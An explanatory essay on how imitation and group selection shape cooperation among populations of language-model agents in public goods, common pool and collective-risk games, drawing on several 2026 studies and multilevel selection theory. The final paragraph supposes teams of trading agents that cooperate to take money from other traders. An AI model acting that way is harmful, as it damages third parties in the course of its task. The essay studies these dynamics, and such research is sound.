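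The results hardly changed in the version with 16 games per generation. Playing more games makes a collective agent less likely to meet only other collective agents, so lucky runs of partners for individual agents probably don't explain why small groups kept cooperating.

### What selection contributed

With weak selection (β = 0.25), the six types remained almost equally common in the small-group public goods game, at 12 to 18 per cent each. The 71 per cent efficiency is therefore roughly what an even mix of the models' strategies achieves without selection. Stronger selection lowered efficiency to 65 and then 49 per cent. Much of the cooperation in this game thus came from the strategies the models had written, and imitation reduced it even in groups of 4.

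In the small-group common pool game, by contrast, efficiency rose from 83 to 94 per cent as selection became stronger, while the share of collective agents fell from 61 to 12 per cent. Under the strongest selection, selfish Gemini agents made up 87 per cent of the population. These agents preserve the stock well in small groups even when nearly everyone is selfish, so selection here favoured a type that was good for the group despite being labelled selfish.

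In groups of 64, stronger selection mainly helped selfish GPT agents. Their share rose from 42 per cent under weak selection to 86 per cent under strong selection in the public goods game, and from 43 to 93 per cent in the collective-risk dilemma. In the common pool game, their share rose from 21 to 61 per cent and overtook that of selfish Claude agents. No large-group condition exceeded 26 per cent efficiency, so cooperation collapsed in large groups at every selection strength (β) tested.

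### The February version

The February version reached a similar conclusion about large groups by a different method.

| | February 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
| Attitudes | collective, exploitative | collective, selfish |
| Information about opponents | each opponent's past moves | number of opponents who cooperated |
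| Copying | the top 64 users keep their type and strategy; the rest copy in proportion to payoff, with a 10% chance of mutation | Fermi rule |
| Maximum length | 200 generations | 2,000 generations |
| Efficiency in groups of 4 (public goods, collective risk, common pool) | 20%, 52%, 73% | 65%, 57%, 91% |
| Efficiency in groups of 64 (same order) | 12%, 20%, 5% | 4%, 23%, 15% |

In both versions, large groups were less efficient than small ones in all three games. But the efficiency of small groups in the public goods game differed widely between versions, at 20 per cent in one and 65 per cent in the other. The researchers changed so much between the two that nobody can tell which change caused the difference.

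The ranking of models also changed between versions. In the February version, exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 agents won all 100 runs of the public goods game at both group sizes, and at least 98 of 100 runs of each of the other two games in groups of 64. In the current version, selfish agents on the same base model make up about 6 per cent of the population in two of the three large-group games. A type's success depends on its competitors and on how the researchers word its attitude.

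Zúñiga Bolívar cites the 2026 work as evidence that newer models lead to worse outcomes for society. Only the February version could support this, because it included older models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. It argued that the most capable models wrote both the best collective strategies and the most effective exploitative ones. But it tested one model per company, so age, size and developer varied together. The current version covers three recent models and does not compare generations.

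Zúñiga Bolívar also points to an apparent conflict with his own prisoner's-dilemma results, in which aggressive agents took over less often than chance would predict when moves were free of errors. He asks whether the selection rule or population size could explain it. Population size cannot explain the sharp drop within Willis and colleagues' experiment, because they used 512 users for both group sizes. The number of players per game is a more likely reason. A defector in a two-player game immediately faces retaliation from the only player it can exploit, whereas in a group of 64 it can exploit 63 others who cannot single it out.

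### Limits of the simulation

Anonymity rules out the reputation effects that sustain giving in a donor game. Players know how many opponents defected, but they cannot withhold cooperation from only the defectors, and they cannot fine anyone.

Communication might help too, as voting on a shared policy did in the fishing experiment. Willis and colleagues point out that precise code makes simulations with hundreds of agents possible but rules out communication, though they doubt communication would be practical in very large groups. They also warned the models in the prompt not to count on shared norms or any agreed pattern of cooperation, which may have made even the collective strategies more cautious.

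Limited feedback is also a problem for models that choose every move. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied a guessing game in which players received feedback only on the group as a whole. People and language models both performed worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people, but no model agents, kept the same guess for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. More people did this in larger groups.

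A player with only two actions cannot give more to make up for someone else's missing contribution. Huynh and colleagues let players pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round. When one agent stopped paying in the last round, groups that had paid exactly their share often failed, while groups that had paid extra could absorb the loss. In their simulation of imitation in a population of 30, selection could favour a model that paid exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high. They did not assign attitudes to their agents, and their groups had only six players, so their result does not contradict the collapse in groups of 64. But it shows that imitation does not always favour the lowest contributor in collective-risk games.

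Willis and colleagues' choice of attitudes strongly influences the results. Three of the six types are instructed to be selfish, so the simulation cannot show how often people would ask for a selfish agent or how a model would behave without such an instruction. The labels are also imprecise. In the common pool game, the strategies that all three models wrote for "collective" resembled the selfish strategies more than those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

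The simulated users can see what others earn and switch to another model at no cost. In the February version, Willis and colleagues acknowledge that brand loyalty and switching costs could slow imitation among real users. They treat the results as a sign of possible risks rather than a forecast.

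## Selection within and between groups

The simulated users in Willis and colleagues' experiment compare their agents with those of any other user, and most of these agents play in different groups. A company that ranks the agents within one team and keeps the best compares them much more narrowly. An agent can harm its whole team and still outperform everyone else in it, so whether selection spreads or removes that agent depends on which agents it is compared with.

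### Why the lowest contributor comes out ahead

Huynh and colleagues examined this with the collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to contribute a combined 120 units to a shared pool. If they fall short, a single lottery for the whole group destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

A player who has paid x in total has 40 − x left. Its expected payoff is s × (40 − x), where s is 1 if the table reached its target and 1 − p if it missed. All six players face the same s, so the gap between any two of them is

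payoff of A − payoff of B = s × (payment of B − payment of A).

As long as p is below 1, s is positive, and whoever pays less earns more, whatever the group achieves.

Suppose that five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth skips one round, contributing only 18. The pool ends at 118 and misses the target. At p = 0.9, the five expect to keep 2.0 units each and the sixth 2.2. If the sixth had contributed its full share, all six would have kept 20. Skipping the round therefore lowers the sixth player's expected payoff by 17.8 units, but still leaves it with a higher expected payoff than the rest of its group.

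A player who cared only about its own payoff would not do this. Huynh and colleagues prove that the game has two kinds of equilibrium, meaning outcomes in which no player can gain by changing only its own payment. Either nobody pays, or the payments add up to exactly 120 and nobody pays more than 40p. Six payments of at most 40p can reach 120 only if p is at least one half. At p = 0.9, paying 20 is in a player's own interest as long as the others pay their shares. Imitation within a single table undermines this equilibrium because it rewards players for earning more than their tablemates, even if they earn less than they could have.

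### Payments that barely follow the risk

The experiment used five models, each from a different company. Each model first played ten games with copies of itself at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 100 per cent. The best possible average payoff across these levels is 25.5 units.

| Base model | Average payment at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
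| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Every model except Grok paid about 20 units at every positive risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped paying at zero risk, where there was nothing to protect. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

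Qwen and Grok agents lost the most. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at about 108, short of 120. Grok agents kept contributing long after the pool had reached 120.

An agent that pays its share at a 10 per cent risk may be strongly risk-averse, preferring a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40, but risk aversion cannot explain payments at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues therefore added a statement to the neutral prompt telling agents that only their own cash payoff mattered. With this addition, zero-risk payments fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units with Claude and from 19.9 to 1.4 with Gemini. Both models still paid about 20 units at risks of 10 and 90 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent.

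In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified correctly whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more at a given risk. Their payments in the game hardly changed with the answer, so ignorance of the payoffs was not the main problem.

The models responded to one another. When Huynh and colleagues placed a single agent beside five scripted partners, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in payments for every model except Grok, while risk explained at most 5 per cent. But agents made the most profitable payments in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice was the fair share that most models pay anyway. Selection among these models therefore acts largely on fixed habits, and a population adjusts to a change in risk mainly by replacing one model with another.

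### From six agents to thirty

To find out which habits would spread, Huynh and colleagues had every pair of models play together in groups with every possible split between the two. They ran ten games per split at risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, then used the average payoffs to simulate imitation under the Fermi rule with β = 1. In this simulation, a newly introduced model either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population therefore consists of a single model nearly all the time, and the simulation measures the share of time it spends with each model.

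When the population consisted of six agents at one table, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its tablemates. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if the researchers picked models at random. These figures imply that the population ran on Qwen about half of the time, since Qwen groups almost never reached the target at any risk and groups of the other models usually did. Small payoff differences limited the strength of selection, since an agent that withholds 2 units gains only 0.2 units on average when its table misses the target at this risk.

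When 30 agents met at randomly formed tables of six, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 per cent but still favoured Qwen at 10 per cent.

A simplified version of the game explains this pattern. Suppose every agent pays 20 except one, which pays 18, and any group that includes this agent misses its target. The table compares this agent's expected payoff with the average payoff of the agents that pay 20, first when its group is the whole population and then when the population is divided into five groups.

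| Risk | Agent that pays 18 | Fair-share players, one table | Fair-share players, five tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 16.9 |

With one table, the agent that skips a payment earns the most at every risk level. With five tables, it earns far less than the average fair-share player when the risk is 50 or 90 per cent, because 24 of the 29 fair-share players sit at tables that reach the target. At 10 per cent risk, it still earns slightly more than that average, since missing the target does little harm.

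A single fair-share player among 29 skippers does worse than the rest at all three risks, because every table misses. At 10 per cent, selection therefore favours a lone skipper among fair-share players but not a lone fair-share player among skippers. At 50 and 90 per cent, each kind of population can resist one newcomer of the other kind, and the long-run result depends on which is harder to overturn. In a mixed population, let P be the chance that all five tablemates of a fair-share player also pay their full share. The fair-share player's expected advantage over a skipper is

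20pP − 2(1 − p).

Its first term is the average gain from sitting at tables that reach the target, and its second is the value of a skipped payment at a table that misses. With β = 1, the population spends eᴸ times as long with everyone paying the fair share as with everyone skipping. L is the sum of the advantage over all possible mixtures. For a population of N agents at tables of six, it works out as

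L = 20p(N − 6)/6 − 2(1 − p)(N − 1).

With six agents, the first term is zero and L is negative at every risk below 100 per cent. With 30 agents, L is about −44 at a risk of 10 per cent, +11 at 50 per cent and +66 at 90 per cent, and these signs match the winners in Huynh and colleagues' simulation. In the simplified game, the winners change from skippers to fair-share players at 7 agents when the risk is 90 per cent and at 14 when it is 50 per cent. In the simulation, they changed at 7 or 8 agents.

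Real groups were less predictable than the simplified ones. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. When the pool entered the last round short by exactly one fair share per agent, Qwen agents contributed nothing 92 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for Gemini agents.

The winners stayed the same when Huynh and colleagues resampled the games, strengthened selection or enlarged the population further, but could change under weak selection or when they removed one of the models. Moving from 6 to 30 agents changes both which agents share a group and which agents they compete against, so the simulation does not establish that a company could fix a single team just by comparing its members with agents elsewhere.

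### Population size and group size

Huynh and colleagues varied the number of agents competing to be copied, with six players in every game. Willis and colleagues instead varied the number of players per game while keeping 512 users, and cooperation collapsed in groups of 64. Increasing the population and increasing the group size have opposite effects on cooperation, which are easy to calculate in a public goods game.

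Let N be the size of the population, n the size of each randomly formed group and k the multiplier. A contributor pays 1 unit and gets k/n of it back. But a non-contributor has slightly more contributors among its groupmates on average, because a contributor can't be its own groupmate. Taking both into account, an agent that always contributes earns less per round than one that never does by

1 − (k/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

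If the whole population forms one group, N equals n and the disadvantage is 1, the full amount contributed. The return on the contribution does not reduce this disadvantage, because every competitor receives it too.

| Group size | Population size | Contributor's disadvantage per round, with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 512 | 0.97 |

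In groups of 4, the disadvantage halves when the population grows from 4 to 512, but it returns almost to its original size when the groups are then enlarged to 64. Adding users beyond 512 would reduce the disadvantage by less than 0.01 with either group size.

In this game the disadvantage persists as long as k is smaller than n, so a larger population cannot by itself make unconditional contributing spread. In the collective-risk game, however, one missing contribution can make everyone in the group lose most of what they have. This large loss allowed Gemini's strategy of contributing exactly its share to spread in the population of 30.

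Group size can also change what the agents do. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Results from groups of 4, 6 and 64 are therefore a poor basis for estimating behavior at intermediate sizes.

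### Two levels of selection

Biologists define altruism as behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another individual's. Martins and Nomura (2026) explain in *Beyond formal equivalence* that selection among individuals should, at first sight, eliminate it. According to multilevel selection theory, described in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, altruism can still spread if the advantage of groups with more altruists outweighs the advantage of selfish members within each group.

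The Price equation can put selection between groups and selection within groups on the same scale. Its selection term, the covariance between a trait and fitness, splits into two parts. One is the covariance between the groups' average trait values and their average fitness. The other is the covariance within each group, averaged over all groups.

In the simplified collective-risk game with five tables, the trait is an agent's total payment. The table below uses expected payoffs instead of relative fitness, which does not change the sign of the result.

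| Risk | Between tables | Within tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.52 | −0.06 | +0.47 |
| 90% | +0.96 | −0.01 | +0.95 |

The within-table part of selection is negative at every risk, because an agent that pays less always does better than its tablemates. With a single table, this is the only part, so selection can only favour lower payments. With five tables, the between-table part is the larger of the two at risks of 50 and 90 per cent.

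Splitting selection into within-group and between-group terms is a way of accounting for payoffs, and a positive between-group term does not mean that groups reproduce. If agents earned money alone and an experimenter sorted them into groups afterwards, groups with more high earners would still have higher average earnings. In the simulations by Huynh and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues, agents copy individuals and then join new groups at random. Groups that happen to contain many cooperators raise their members' payoffs but last only until the next regrouping.

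*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, models groups that reproduce. Agents play within their group and have offspring in proportion to their payoff, and the offspring stay in the same group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it sometimes splits in two and replaces another group chosen at random. Otherwise, one of its members dies. Groups of cooperators split more often because they grow faster, not because a separate rule rewards them.

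If each cooperative act costs c and gives another member b, and there are m groups, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m.

The condition assumes weak selection, many groups and rare splitting. In a donor game with b = 2 and c = 1, the number of groups must exceed the number of members in each group. A population of 1,000 agents meets the condition when divided into 100 groups of 10, where b/c must exceed 1.1, but not when divided into 25 groups of 40, where b/c must exceed 2.6. Movement between groups makes cooperation harder to sustain because defectors can enter cooperative groups.

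The effects in the two simulations are weaker than in this model because random regrouping keeps breaking up cooperative groups. If offspring stay together, members of a group become more alike and groups differ more from one another, which makes selection between groups more effective.

The groups that contribute the most do not always have the highest payoffs. Grok's groups contributed the most and had the lowest average payoff of the five models. At a risk of 10 per cent, players in a group that contributes nothing keep 36 units each on average, while players who each contribute their fair share keep 20. Selection between groups would then favour contributing nothing. At a risk of 90 per cent, a group has the highest expected total payoff when it contributes exactly 120 units, regardless of who contributes them. Three players who contribute everything and three who contribute nothing have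 as much left between them as six who each contribute 20.

Biological models also show that selection between groups can preserve free-riding when enough other members do the necessary work. In *Beneficial laggards*, a model of games with a contribution threshold, selection within and between groups could maintain a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders rather than maximize the number of cooperators. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* describes a model in which cheaters can even be essential for the long-term survival of cooperators.

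### Group selection on prompts

*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026) applied group selection to inherited prompts. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

The theory predicts this contrast when a player can gain by exploiting its own group. Mutation bias alone could not explain the contrast if the model rewrites prompts in the same way under both kinds of selection, because a fixed bias towards generosity or selfishness would push both populations in the same direction.

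A population can remain prosocial under group selection for two reasons. Groups with helpful prompts may do better and replace the others, so that selection maintains helpfulness. Or the model may write helpful prompts anyway, and group selection only has to leave them in place. A neutral condition that replaces whole groups at random distinguishes between these explanations. If prompts stay equally prosocial under random replacement, then individual selection destroys cooperation but group selection is not needed to sustain it.

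Copying whole groups also increases the role of chance. A population of 80 agents in eight groups has only eight units to select from. If all groups do equally well and copying is exact, each group's prompts have a 1 in 8 chance of eventually taking over, however many agents the group contains. An experiment therefore needs many independent runs, even if each run includes hundreds of agents.

Merely knowing that their group has rivals may also lead agents to cooperate more. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) put agents into teams for a prisoner's-dilemma tournament. Combining play within teams with competition between them substantially increased cooperation, including in a first encounter. This increase came from existing agents changing their behavior, so it isn't evidence that cooperative prompts left more copies. To rule out this effect, an experiment on group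 selection can give agents the same information about competition in every condition.

Cooperation can survive individual selection. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation persisted among 50 GPT-4o agents through 100 generations of evolving prompts, though its stability depended heavily on the network that linked them. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can retaliate directly against a defector. Three of Vallinder and Hughes's five Claude populations also became more cooperative while the experimenters ranked agents individually. Group selection matters most when players cannot retaliate against a specific defector.

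### Selection between teams in deployment

A deployment involves selection between groups if people keep, drop or copy agents according to how well their whole team did. Suppose a company runs 20 teams of agents on similar work. Each month it shuts down the worst team and replaces it with a copy of the best, using all of that team's prompts. An agent that gets ahead by hindering its teammates then risks being shut down with them. If the company instead ranks the agents within each team and copies the top one's prompt, it recreates selection within a single group, where the agent that contributes least wins.

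Most comparisons in a market would fall between these cases. Users who see how much other people's agents earn and switch to the most profitable kind are selecting individual agents from a large population. Teams of agents may affect those earnings, but users don't copy a team as a unit.

Developers can also reward individual prompts for their groups' results. *C-Evolve* (2025) improves sets of prompts whose separate answers to a question are combined. It scores each prompt by the average performance of all the groups it belongs to, smoothed over time, and keeps and copies the highest-scoring prompts. Because members of a group receive equal credit for its performance, a prompt cannot raise its score by outperforming the others in that group.

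In the simplified collective-risk game with five tables, scoring each agent by its table's average payoff would remove the skipper's remaining advantage at a risk of 10 per cent. Under individual scoring, the skipper earns 19.8 units and the average fair-share player 19.7. Under table-average scoring, the skipper gets 18.3 and the average fair-share player still gets 19.7. Developers need several groups that differ from one another, because with only one table all six agents would have the same score and selection could not distinguish between them.

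That second condition may be difficult to meet. If every team runs on the same base model with the same default prompt, their results will differ mostly by luck, so the best team, which the others copy, will mostly have been lucky. If employees constantly copy useful prompts between teams, the teams also become more alike, and an exploitative prompt can spread even if the teams that adopt it do worse.

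Willis and colleagues warn that imitation based on performance alone will tend to lead large groups to poor collective outcomes. They suggest testing whether developers can counteract this by training models to favour prosocial outcomes or by mentioning collective welfare in default system prompts. Such measures change agents' initial behaviour, but selection can still undo the change if users are free to switch to agents that earn more.

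Selection between teams may not benefit anyone outside them. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* notes that altruistic groups can succeed by being more productive or by winning direct confrontations with other groups. A company that copied its most profitable team of trading agents would reward teams that waste less, but also teams whose members cooperate to take money from other traders.
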